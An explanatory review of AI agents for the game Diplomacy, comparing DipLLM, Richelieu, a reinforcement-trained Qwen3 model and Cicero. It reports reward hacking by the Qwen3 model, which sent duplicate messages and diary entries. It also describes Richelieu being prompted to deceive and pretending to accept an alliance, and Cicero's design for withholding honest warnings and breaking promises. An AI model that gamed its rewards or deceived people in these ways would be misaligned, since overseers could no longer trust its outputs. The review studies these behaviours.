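| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 68.8% |

DipLLM leads Cicero by 2.2 percentage points. Given the standard errors that Xu and colleagues report, 0.1 points for DipLLM and 0.3 for Cicero, this lead would be far too large to arise by chance. But the paper's standard errors are hard to explain, because they imply different numbers of games. An error of 0.2 points on DipLLM's win rate would normally require about 43,000 games, while the error of 0.7 points on its survival rate would require only about 5,000. The errors may instead measure the variation between a few batches of games, in which case they are only rough estimates of the uncertainty.

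Turning off search made the tests faster, and Xu and colleagues consider it fair because any of the agents could use search. But the older agents, DORA, DNVI and Cicero, were built to search, so a comparison without it measures only how well their networks play alone. In the 2021 tests by Bakhtin and colleagues, adding search to an imitation network raised its score against six DipNets from 23.4% to 48.1%.

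The pool of opponents doesn't include Diplodocus, although Meta released its networks along with Cicero's. Diplodocus would have been a more natural opponent than Cicero, since Meta designed it for no-press games and it finished first in the tournament with people that Bakhtin and colleagues ran in 2022. Without that comparison, DipLLM's lead over Cicero doesn't establish DipLLM as the strongest no-press agent.

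Xu and colleagues also played DipLLM alone against six Ciceros that used search. They report that its "win rate", by which they probably mean its sum-of-squares score, stayed above an equal share of 14.3% even as they gave Cicero more search. In a related test against Cicero, DipLLM scored 16.7% without search but won only 13.1% of its games outright. When DipLLM ran a small search, its score rose to 18.1% with five rollouts and 20.2% with ten.

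The best evidence for DipLLM's strength is that it scored above par against Cicero with search. But the test only pitted one DipLLM against six Ciceros, and one Cicero might also have scored above par against six DipLLMs.

### Where the improvement comes from

To separate the effects of factorization and fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues tested four versions of the language model alone against six DipNets.

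| Orders chosen | Fine-tuned | Score | Outright wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| All at once | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| One unit at a time | No | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| One unit at a time | Yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

Fine-tuning barely helped when the model had to give all its orders at once. Asking for one order at a time raised its score to 9.9% without any Diplomacy training, and fine-tuning then tripled that score.

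It is less clear that factorization itself explains the jump. A language model that writes all its orders in one answer also bases each one on those it has already written. But only the step-by-step version includes a list of options in each request. In the sample prompt, the Ionian fleet has only six options, although it could also legally hold or move to Albania. Xu and colleagues don't explain how the program picks the options. A short list of sensible orders would help a weak player a great deal, whether or not it chose its orders in sequence.

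*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) also supports the idea that presentation matters. Its language models, which play the full-press game without fine-tuning, at first gave many invalid support orders and left too many units holding. One of them, Mistral-Small, ordered 58.9% of its units to hold. A clearer ranking of the kinds of order to consider cut this to 45.8%, and stronger encouragement to take risks cut it to 40.8%.

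DipLLM's 29.4% is a good result for an agent that doesn't search, but in the 2021 tests against six DipNets, SearchBot scored 49.4% and DNVI-NPU 45.6%, both with search. The scoring may differ slightly, because Xu and colleagues seem to apply the sum-of-squares formula even to games that somebody wins, which gives the winner less than 100%. The formula gives an outright winner at least 56%, so counting wins in full would raise DipLLM's score to 40.5% at most. By this measure, fine-tuning on search results recovers only part of what search adds during play.

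Xu and colleagues also compared DipLLM with DipNet after training both further on the same games. With very little data DipNet was better, as expected, since it had already learned from many thousands of human games. DipLLM overtook it at 100 games and led by 6.7 percentage points at 500. This suggests that a general language model can learn the game quickly. However, some of the lead may come from the new loss, because DipLLM trained with it and DipNet trained with the approach used for DORA.

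General knowledge alone is not enough. In a pool with three general-purpose models and no other specialist, DipLLM scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the size of the gap is out of date. The figures also contain an error, since DipLLM is listed as winning 69.7% of its games outright but holding the most centres in only 68.2%, and an outright winner always has the most centres.

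### What DipLLM learned

To check that fine-tuning brings the model closer to the search policy, Xu and colleagues looked at an opening turn. The search mostly chose between two actions, which differed in whether the army in Munich moved to Silesia or the Ruhr. The model gave both actions a low probability before fine-tuning and a much higher one afterwards. The paper describes this as England's opening, but England starts with no units in Munich, a German home centre, so the power was presumably Germany. One opening position is weak evidence about the rest of the game, especially since the opening appears in every training game.

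Xu and colleagues also describe one of DipLLM's wins as an example of deception. In spring 1909, DipLLM, playing England, was in a standoff with France, which Cicero controlled. England's armies in Burgundy and Picardy kept the French units occupied while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic Ocean. By fall 1910 England had taken Spain, and a few turns later it held all of France.

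As with Diplodocus's attack on Zijlstra, the moves alone don't show a plan to mislead, though a human player might well have planned the land threat as a feint. DipLLM chooses orders for one turn at a time, and the armies could have been in place for ordinary reasons when the attack at sea became the best available move.

### Data, GPUs and time per move

Published figures for the resources these agents use are incomplete and measure different things. The position counts in the table are estimates based on the training settings.

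| Agent | Positions searched for training | GPUs for training | How it normally chooses a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | At least 100 million | 192 for about a week (two-player version) | Search |
| DNVI-NPU | At least 8.5 million | No separate figure | Search |
| Cicero | Not published | Up to 448, or 256 | Search |
| DipLLM | About 10,000, for 500 games | Not published | One request to the language model per unit |

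Xu and colleagues give the figure of 448 GPUs for Cicero. The training commands in ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a public copy of Meta's code, specify 256 GPUs for each agent. The two numbers may describe different runs. In both cases the self-play loop needs a large cluster, and according to the repository's instructions, training on a single machine with eight GPUs may be very slow.

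The 1.5% figure is uncertain because the papers on DORA, DNVI and Cicero don't give the amount of data used. Xu and colleagues estimated it from GPU use, so the comparison of data is in effect another comparison of hardware, and it depends on assumptions about how fast each system generated games.

A rough check suggests that the 1.5% estimate could be far too high. If DipLLM's full training set was the 500 games in the comparison with DipNet, the estimate implies that Cicero trained on about 33,000 games. DORA's settings point to at least 100 million positions, which is two million games even at 50 positions per game. If Cicero's training was anywhere near that scale, DipLLM used far less than 1.5% as much data.

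The amount of search needed is correspondingly smaller. Five hundred games with 20 movement turns each contain about 10,000 positions to search. At two minutes per position, the time SearchBot took for a move in live games, one GPU could search them all in two weeks, compared with almost 400 years by the same calculation for DORA's training.

But these figures leave out earlier work. DipNet was trained on a large collection of human games, and the search relied on a value function from earlier reinforcement learning. Llama 3 had already been trained on general text, which took far more computation than training any Diplomacy agent. Someone who can download all three doesn't have to repeat that work. For a new game with no human records and no trained value function, researchers would have to produce equivalents of the first two, which could require much of the computation that DipLLM avoids.

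DipLLM takes 10% to 20% as long as Cicero to play a turn. Xu and colleagues give this figure alongside their tests against Cicero with search, so it presumably refers to that version. Their main comparison of strength used Cicero without search, which would be much faster. DipLLM also slows down as it gains units, because it queries an eight-billion-parameter model once per unit, up to 17 times a turn. Xu and colleagues list Cicero at 2.7 billion parameters, but that is the size of the language model that writes its messages, which is not used in no-press games.

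DipLLM therefore does most of its search in a single round of labelling before training, rather than during play. Each later game then needs less computation, but the model learns only from positions that DipNet reached. DipNet is a weak player, so its games may rarely include the positions that arise between strong players, such as well-organised defences against a leader. The positions in DORA's training loop, by contrast, change as the agent improves. Xu and colleagues list the reliance on other models' games as a limitation and suggest that the language model could generate its own games through self-play.

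## Language-model agents that learn without equilibrium search

DipLLM can play without search, but it learned from games that a piKL search had scored. Two agents for full-press Diplomacy use no equilibrium search in either training or play. Richelieu, from 2024, keeps written records of past games and consults them as it plays, without changing its language model. In late 2025 the company Good Start Labs trained a language model by having it play thousands of games and rewarding it mainly for gaining supply centres.

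### How Richelieu works

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, set out to build an agent that needs no records of human games. They used existing language models, of which GPT-4 gave the best results. At the start of a game, a program gives the model the map, the rules and some strategic advice. On each turn it then takes the model through six steps:

1. **Judge the other players.** The model infers what each power wants. It names the power it most needs to weaken and the best ally against that power.
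2. **Choose a subgoal**, such as containing a distant power that is growing too fast. Guan and colleagues added this step because language models tend to chase short-term gains.
3. **Check the subgoal against past games.** The program finds earlier turns with a similar position and subgoal, and shows the model how they turned out. The model then revises its subgoal.
4. **Negotiate.** Before replying to a player, the model considers whether that player is lying and whether to deceive them in return. It compares the player's words with the aims it inferred in step 1, the player's record of honesty and similar cases in memory.
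5. **Write the orders.**
6. **Record the turn.** The program saves the position, messages, orders and subgoal. It scores the subgoal, and updates the score as later turns show how well the subgoal worked.

Guan and colleagues filled the memory by having copies of Richelieu play all seven powers. The benefit levelled off as new records came to resemble old ones.

An example from the paper shows what the memory changed. Richelieu, playing France, was winning a war against Austria while Russia was close to defeating Turkey. Before self-play, it refused Austria's offer of a truce, and Russia went on to win the game. In a similar position after self-play, it offered Austria a truce so that Austria could turn against Russia, and France finished with the most centres.

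Richelieu does use some human knowledge. The strategic advice in its prompt draws on books about Diplomacy, and GPT-4's training data presumably included much more about the game. The advice also allows Richelieu to "actively deceive others to achieve his own goals". In one game as Germany, it suspected that England's offer of an alliance was a trick. It pretended to accept, kept its unit in Belgium, and told France that it wanted peace. England then attacked Belgium and failed. Because the prompt had invited Richelieu to deceive, the example is weak evidence about whether a language model would do so without encouragement.

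### Richelieu's results

Richelieu played full-press games against Cicero in which one agent controlled three powers and the other controlled four, with each copy playing for itself. Averaged over both arrangements, a copy of Richelieu won 6.8% of its games outright and a copy of Cicero won 6.1%. If we also count drawn games in which the copy held the most centres, the figures are 15.2% and 13.0%.

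Guan and colleagues typically played 1,000 games per test. If each arrangement had that many, the gap in outright wins has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The larger gap, of 2.2 points, has a standard error of about 0.6 points and is probably not due to chance. Richelieu therefore seems to have been slightly better than Cicero in these games, but none of the players were human.

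The next table shows the results as Guan and colleagues added Richelieu's parts to GPT-4 one at a time. Three copies of each version played against four copies of Cicero. "Defeated" includes players who still had units when someone else won.

| Version | Outright wins | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + judging the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| + subgoals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
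| + negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + reflection on memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| + records from self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Subgoals made the biggest difference to the win rate. The negotiation steps added only half a point, which is surprising in a game that depends so much on negotiation. But they might have helped more, or less, if they had been added after the memory.

Self-play also helped with other language models. Llama 3's win rate rose from 2.3 points below Cicero's to almost the same level. Two Chinese models, Spark Desk and ERNIE Bot, improved but still won less often than Cicero.

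Guan and colleagues also tested how accurately Richelieu inferred relationships and other players' subgoals. It was correct about 86% of the time for relationships and about 75% of the time for subgoals. All the players in this test were copies of Richelieu, because other agents don't state their subgoals. Players that follow the same prompts are probably easier for Richelieu to predict than other players, so these figures may not apply to games with people.

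Guan and colleagues report that in no-press games Richelieu outscored six older agents, including SearchBot, DORA and Cicero. Later evidence makes this result harder to accept. For their tests of DipLLM, Xu and colleagues built a prompted agent with Richelieu's social reasoning, subgoals and reflection. It did so poorly in one-against-six no-press games that they left it out of their main comparison. This was not a direct test of Richelieu, because the agent was a reconstruction and they don't mention giving it a memory filled by self-play.

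### Training the model on its own results

Reinforcement learning can train a model to play better without looking up old games. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also applies it to bargaining, a simpler kind of negotiation, with the aim of producing a negotiator that needs no separate program for strategy.

For full-press Diplomacy, the best-documented example is Good Start Labs' training of Qwen3-235B, an open 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses two of the company's training runs, one that improved the model and one that didn't. Like DipLLM's training, the runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The model played through the software from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, using tools to inspect the board,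 send messages, submit orders and keep a private diary.

Good Start Labs has released a trained model, apparently from the successful run. According to the model's documentation, *Diplomacy RL*, it always played France, and copies of xAI's Grok 4 Fast played the other six powers. The opponents never changed, so this was not self-play. Such training moves the model toward a best response to Grok 4 Fast rather than an equilibrium, and the model may do badly against other opponents.

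Each run had 25 training steps of 128 games each, or 3,200 games. Games stopped after ten phases, only a few game years. Yan and colleagues put the overall cost of training at about $30,000, which is roughly $9 per game if it covers one run or $5 if it covers both. Training without equilibrium search can still be expensive because a very large model has to write out its reasoning, messages and orders in every game.

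### Rewards and advantages

The model's reward for a game was the sum of several terms:

- 1 point for each supply centre gained, and −1 for each one lost.
- 0.2 points per phase for each centre above the three that France starts with.
- 0.02 points for each message sent in a movement phase, and −0.05 for each message in a retreat or adjustment phase, when there is less to discuss.
- −0.1 points for each incorrectly written tool call, and −0.5 if the game's transcript exceeded its length limit.

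None of these terms depends on whether the model told the truth or kept its agreements.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares games with each other. At each step, the model plays eight groups of 16 games, and the games in a group share the same starting conditions. If R₁, …, R_K are the total rewards in a group of K games, the **advantage** of game i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_K) / K.

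Training then raises the probability of the text the model wrote in games with a positive advantage and lowers it for games with a negative one. The group average replaces a value function as the estimate of a normal result.

Here is an invented group of four games, with no penalties:

| Game | Reward from centres | Messages in movement phases | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 20 | 6.4 | +1.75 |
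| B | 4.0 | 20 | 4.4 | −0.25 |
| C | 4.0 | 70 | 5.4 | +0.75 |
| D | 2.0 | 20 | 2.4 | −2.25 |

The average reward is 4.65. The model did equally well on the board in games B and C, but it sent 50 more messages in C. Those messages earn an extra point, as much as capturing a centre. Training therefore encourages the model's play in C and discourages its play in B.

The method also doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones within a game. If the model wins a game with a clever attack but also makes a foolish promise, training makes both more likely. Only a comparison over many games can separate the good decisions from the bad.

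### How well the trained model plays

Over the released model's 25 training steps, its average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, but its average number of centres rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. Dividing the board's 34 centres equally among seven powers would give each 4.86, so training brought France from less than an equal share to about an equal share against Grok 4 Fast.

Part of the increase in reward must have come from messages. If 4.87 is the final number of centres and France never held more than that, its centres could have earned at most 5.6 points, with 1.87 for gaining them and 3.74 for holding them through all ten phases. Messages are the only other source of reward, so the remaining 1.4 points would take at least 70 messages per game. The model also went from 117 steps of writing and tool use per game to 221.

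These figures all come from the training games. Good Start Labs stopped the run at 25 of a planned 240 steps and did not test the model separately. There are no reported matches against Cicero, any other search-based agent, or people. We therefore don't know how the model compares with the agents in earlier sections, or whether it can play any power other than France. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4 Fast date from 2025, so the same training might work much better with current models.

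### What changed in the model's behaviour

To find out what the model had learned, Yan and colleagues ran thousands of long transcripts through a different language model, Gemma 3 27B, and used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's internal activity into about 262,000 features. Each feature ideally responds to one concept, such as royalty or threats. The researchers then looked for features that became more or less common during training, and had a language model group similar ones.

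As training went on, the model more often divided the map into "my area" and "your area". It also began using royal titles and referring to Napoleon, and this imperial persona became much more common around step 13. It issued more ultimatums and sometimes switched languages mid-conversation. How often it corrected its own reasoning, with phrases like "Wait", also changed.

Some of these habits may help in negotiation, but the Napoleonic style could be a side effect of always playing France. The training had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original way of writing, so a harmless habit that appeared in successful games could spread.

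Yan and colleagues tested their descriptions by showing people two excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. The description of the division of the map raised people's accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the description of the imperial persona raised it by 35. But 10 of the 18 descriptions made people less accurate. The study was small, with 277 answers in total.

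One of the unhelpful descriptions, written by a language model that had read summaries of the games, was that the Diplomacy-playing model increasingly proposed peace just before attacking. People given this description picked the later excerpt 25% of the time, compared with 48% without it. This is weak evidence either way about whether training made the model more deceptive, because a short excerpt can rarely show both a promise and the attack that breaks it. Settling the question would require comparing the model's promises with its later orders.

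### The run that failed

The two runs earned similar rewards until about step 9, when the successful one pulled ahead. Yan and colleagues traced the difference to a single feature, which responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase. This feature began to change around step 6 in the successful run but stayed roughly constant in the other, because that model never learned to use the tool properly.

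The failure was thus at least partly due to trouble operating the software, not to strategy or negotiation. Some of the improvement in the successful run may likewise have come from operating the software better. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026), by Good Start Labs' chief executive, reports that training Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy improved its results by over 10% on other games, including the card game Hanabi and the word puzzle Wordle. The model also did better on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. Duffy credits skills such as keeping track of context and adapting to changing priorities. More reliable tool use could also explain some of the gain on the practical tests, and a model could learn that without Diplomacy.

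### Duplicate messages

In the successful run, the model also learned to send the same message repeatedly. Each copy sent in a movement phase earned 0.02 points, whether or not it told anybody anything new. This is **reward hacking**: the model raised its reward in a way that the designers had not intended. (The researchers' own summary, *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026), gives the reward as 0.2 points per message, but the paper and the model's documentation both give 0.02.)

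More surprisingly, the model began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Both kinds of repetition increased together, and Yan and colleagues confirmed both by searching the transcripts for repeated text. They describe this as reward hacking that spread to a similar but unrewarded action.

The way GRPO assigns credit may explain the duplicate diary entries. A game with many duplicate messages tends to have a higher advantage, and training then reinforces everything the model wrote in that game, including its diary. The model may also have learned to repeat itself in general, not just in messages. Yan and colleagues did not test either explanation. One test would be to retrain the model without the message reward and see whether the duplicate diary entries disappear.

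### Putting the learned behaviour into a prompt

Yan and colleagues also tried to get some of the benefit without training. They gave the original Qwen3 model, again playing France, instructions that described ten behaviours, with three examples of each from the training games. The behaviours included building coalitions, issuing ultimatums, dividing the map and opposing Germany. France averaged 43.65 points with the added text and 38.20 without it, an improvement of 14%.

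The statistics are less convincing than they look. The paper describes ten games in each condition and gives a t-statistic of 2.91, with a p-value of 0.006. If the reported spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 points are standard deviations, then

t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / n),

where n is the number of games in each condition. With n = 10, t is 2.06 and the p-value is about 0.05, which is borderline. The published 2.91 requires n = 20. Either the researchers played twice as many games as they describe, or they used the total of 20 games as the size of each group.

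Even if the improvement is real, the experiment can't show which of the ten behaviours caused it. The model without the added text received no extra strategic advice, so ordinary advice about playing France might have helped just as much.

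## How Cicero ties its messages to its plans

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play full-press Diplomacy, uses a planning program to choose its orders and a language model to write its messages. Richelieu and Good Start Labs' agent each use one language model for both tasks. To tie its messages to its plans, Cicero gives the language model an **intent** for each message, which is a list of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The language model has learned to write what a player with that plan would say.

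Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe Cicero in the *Science* article *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Most of the technical detail is in the same team's supplement, listed under its corresponding authors (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

### One reply, step by step

In the article's main example, Cicero plays Austria. It has offered Italy an alliance and asked for support into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero produces its answer in five steps:

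1. **Predict.** A network that imitates human players reads the board and Cicero's conversations, and estimates how likely each player is to choose various orders.
2. **Plan.** A search shifts these predictions toward orders that score well, and then picks Cicero's own orders.
3. **Choose an intent.** Here it includes Austria's army moving from Vienna to Bohemia, with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia.
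4. **Write.** The language model writes several possible replies that fit the intent.
5. **Filter.** Other programs reject replies that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

The reply in the example is "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL," which means that Austria's army in Serbia will support Italy's unit in Greece as it moves to Bulgaria. If Italy writes back, Cicero repeats the steps. When time runs out, it plays its latest plan.

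### Predicting orders from a conversation

The training data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy. Players could talk in 40,408 of them and exchanged about 12.9 million messages. The imitation network learned from these games how conversations affect orders, so Italy's question about Bulgaria can change the orders the network predicts for both sides.

A network that only imitates human players is easy to fool. In an example from the supplement, the network gives England a 94% probability of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England never agreed to this, and the network gives that move an 85% probability. People rarely send such thanks without a real agreement, so the network treats the message as evidence of one. The search can correct this because it also accounts for whether the move is good for England.

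Cicero plans with DiL-piKL, the search that Diplodocus also uses, but has to allow for private conversations. Suppose Cicero plays Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice. A single search over all seven players would let France respond to a plan it has never heard about. Cicero therefore runs six separate searches, each covering itself and one other player. Each search uses only the messages between those two, and a faster network that doesn't take messages as input supplies the other five players' orders.

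Cicero does not try to classify incoming messages as true or false. If Italy promises support, the imitation network makes that support more likely. If Italy would gain by attacking Vienna instead, the search moves some of the probability to the attack. How much it moves depends on the penalty λ, which here varies between 0.001 and 0.3. (Cicero also raises it in uncertain positions and, like Diplodocus, on the first turn.)

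### Allowing for agreements it cannot see

If Cicero predicts each of the six other players separately, it misses any coordination among them. Brown and colleagues give the example of Germany privately agreeing to support France's move into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't tell which they chose, but it should expect their orders to match.

To allow for this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders from its separate predictions and weights each combination by

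w(a) = P(a) / [P(a₁) × … × P(a₆)].

P(a) is the probability that a network that has learned which orders go together assigns to the whole combination. The denominator is the probability the combination would have if the six players chose independently.

Suppose this network assigns a 45% probability to France and Germany both picking the Ruhr, 45% to both picking Munich, and 5% to each of the two mismatches. Each player then picks each province half the time, so if they chose independently, every combination would have a 25% probability. The matching combinations get a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and the mismatches get 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If the separate predictions for the two players also give each province 50%, the weights raise the share of matching orders from 50% to 90%.

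The network learned these patterns through self-play based on **CoShar-piKL** ("correlated and shared piKL"). Ordinary piKL has a separate anchor policy for each player. CoShar-piKL has one anchor, τ, for everybody's orders together:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp{ [Q₁(a₁) + … + Q₇(a₇)] / λ },

where Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's average score from its own part of the combination. If the Ruhr and Munich are equally good for both players, the exponential factor is the same for all four combinations. The policy then keeps the anchor's 90% rate of matching orders.

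This also means the program doesn't have to simulate conversations during self-play, which would take a very large amount of computation. People's orders in the original games already reflect what they agreed in private, so an anchor that imitates their combined orders includes the effects of those conversations.

The team could not run CoShar-piKL exactly, because 35 candidate actions for each of seven players give about 64 billion combinations. Training instead used a one-step approximation with the same kind of weighting as above. CoShar-piKL therefore shaped Cicero's networks, but Cicero uses the pairwise search during play.

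Brown and colleagues tested the resulting value function by playing one agent against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders. The agent scored 55%, compared with 47% with a value function trained by Diplodocus's method. In a pool of agents that acted independently, the value function trained by Diplodocus's method did better, scoring 26% against 22%. This fits the idea that Cicero's value function had learned values that assume coordination.

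### Choosing the intent

Once Cicero has a prediction for the other six players, it chooses the action a that maximises

u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score from action a, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a after the same conversations. The second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has said, but only slightly. Suppose the imitation network gives an 80% probability to the orders Cicero has promised and 1% to a stab. Cicero will then choose the stab if its expected score is more than 0.003 × ln 80, or about 1.3 percentage points, higher than that of the promised orders.

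The list of candidate actions also restrains Cicero. It ranks a longer list by how likely each action is given the conversation, then considers only the top 35 for each player. Cicero may therefore not consider a stab that seems very unlikely after a friendly exchange.

Cicero's action becomes its half of the intent. The partner's half is closer to a proposal than a prediction. Cicero considers partner actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the top action, according to both the search and a model of what people would talk about at that point. If the top action has a probability of 40%, for example, any action with a probability of at least 4% qualifies. Cicero then picks the one that is best for itself. In the Austrian example, the intent could therefore include a request for Tyrolia's support even if Italy was more likely to do something else.

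Cicero takes its orders for later turns from an imitation model, without any search. Its messages about what it will do next year therefore describe what a person might plan in its position, not a decision its planning program has made.

### Adding intents to the training messages

The human games record messages and orders but not what each player had in mind when writing. Labeling every message with the orders the two players finally gave would be the simplest solution, but it fails when the writer was lying or changed plans later in the turn.

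Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a separate model to infer orders from a conversation. They excluded the 5% of turns that seemed most dishonest from its training data. To find these turns, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely somebody was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

They then used this model to label each message. In one conversation from the article, England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France answers that the unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. To label England's question, the program hides everything after it and adds two invented messages in which both players say they have entered those orders. The model then predicts that the North Sea fleet supports Belgium and that the unit in Belgium holds. The label for England's later message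 is support for the move to Holland.

On 194 messages that the team labelled by hand, the basic version of this model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and leaving out the dishonest turns raised it to 97%.

The language model then learned to write each human message from its label, the board and the earlier conversation. Its training data still contained lies, but if a player promised support and then attacked, the label would normally be the promised support. The model therefore learned to match its words to the orders in the label, much as it would have if every player had been honest.

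During play, the label is Cicero's real current plan, so the message should describe that plan truthfully. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". It also means that the language model doesn't have to work out which moves are legal or sensible. Researchers disagree about how honest Cicero was in practice, which a later section discusses, but the design itself leaves several gaps:

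- Cicero can change its plan after sending a message, and nothing requires it to tell the other player.
- An intent contains only orders, so it does not control what Cicero says about its reasons, its feelings or past events.
- People rarely announce attacks truthfully, so the language model had few examples to learn from when the plan is hostile.

To test the effect of intents, two expert players from the Cicero team rated messages written for 126 positions, without knowing which model had written them. With intents, 92.9% of messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83.3% for a model given the board but no intent. The experts rated 37.3% of messages as high quality with intents and 29.4% without. About one message in 14 still contradicted the plan even with intents, so Cicero also checks each message before sending it.

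### The filters

Cicero filters out nonsense messages with sixteen classifiers that look for mistakes language models often make. The team trained them to tell real messages from ones damaged by a program, for example by swapping Paris for Picardy, changing a number or replacing half the words with plausible guesses. Other classifiers in the set target mistakes with words like "can't" or bad explanations after "because". Cicero rejects a message if any classifier's score passes its limit. Together, the classifiers caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test and rejected 53% of all the messages they checked in live games.

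One filter checks whether a message contradicts Cicero's plan. It estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders from the conversation, with and without the new message, and rejects the message if including it lowers that probability by more than half a percentage point. For example, if Cicero is playing Austria and plans to support Italy into Bulgaria, a reply refusing that support should be rejected.

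The team set the limit using 1,013 messages, only 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%), but it also rejected about 240 of the 993 that did not (24%). It checks messages only against Cicero's own orders for the current turn.

**Giving too much away.** An honest message can warn the person Cicero is about to attack. The value filter estimates how much each message would cost:

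1. Write eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, repeat the search as if Cicero had sent it, to predict how the recipient would respond.
3. Calculate Cicero's expected score if it goes ahead with its planned orders.
4. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.1, discard the worst three and pick one of the others at random.

In the two-centre game, an attacker who strikes A wins 0.67 on average at equilibrium. If an honest message makes the defender cover A 90% of the time, that average drops to 0.2, so the filter would favour a message that didn't mention A.

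The team set the limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. In 62% of the cases where Diplomacy experts preferred one of two messages, they chose the one the filter had kept, which is only a little better than chance.

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Cicero often stopped writing to players it planned to attack. He says the value filter rejected every candidate message because each was honest about the attack. The filter rule in the supplement couldn't do this alone, since it always keeps five of the eight messages. Other filters may have rejected those five, or Zijlstra may be remembering a different version.

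Cicero uses a list of words and phrases to filter out insults while allowing normal Diplomacy talk such as "Let's attack France". The filter rejected three or four of about 1,300 messages in a sample from live games.

The remaining simple rules reject exact repeats, very short messages that open a conversation or follow another short message, and messages that look like web addresses or website notices. They also block about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the language model tended to generate made-up claims about these topics. Together with the rude-language list, these rules rejected about 15% of the sample.

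Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move to Venice, then objected to the move. The team member playing Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### Replanning after a reply

Another example in the article shows how one reply can change the plan. Cicero plays France and has been fighting England. It proposes to end the fight so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy. The team then tried three different answers from England:

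| England's answer | Cicero's prediction and new plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | Predicts that England will withdraw with 85% probability. Moves the fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast. |
| Refuses, because it expects Cicero to stab it | Predicts an attack with about 90% probability. Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps the armies on the coast. |
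| Agrees, but only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Moves the fleet back but keeps the armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. |

The last case shows why Cicero needs the search as well as the imitation network. England's offer sounds friendly, and a model that only imitated people might have accepted all of it.

All this has to happen quickly in live games. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs, so the team used a separate machine for each of the six conversations and another for the orders. Cicero used a model trained on human timing to help decide whether to write to a player. The team made Cicero send more messages than that model predicted, because the top 5% of players send almost 2.5 times as many messages as the average player.

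### The online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and no game continued past the game year 1908. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game, and faced 82 people. It averaged a sum-of-squares score of 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%.

Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that Cicero scored more than twice as much as its opponents. Part of that gap arises because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% leaves the other six players an average of 12.4%. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

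Cicero ranked tenth of 83 participants by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game. It ranked fourth among the 46 participants who played more than once, which puts it in the top 10%, and second among the 19 who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. As with Diplodocus's tournament, though, 40 games are probably too few to rank Cicero precisely among the best players.

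Nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against an AI, although the website tells users that it takes part in AI research. Brown and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected people to treat a known AI differently. In earlier no-press tests, some players had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. After the experiment, the team informed all the players and asked permission to publish their conversations. Only one player had said, in a chat after a game, that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

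The league therefore shows that Cicero could compete with a mixed group of people who took it for a person, but not how well it would do against people who knew what it was and could look for weaknesses. The short turns may also have helped, since Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in Communications of the ACM three days after Meta's announcement, thought people might still do better in longer games, which leave more time for negotiation.

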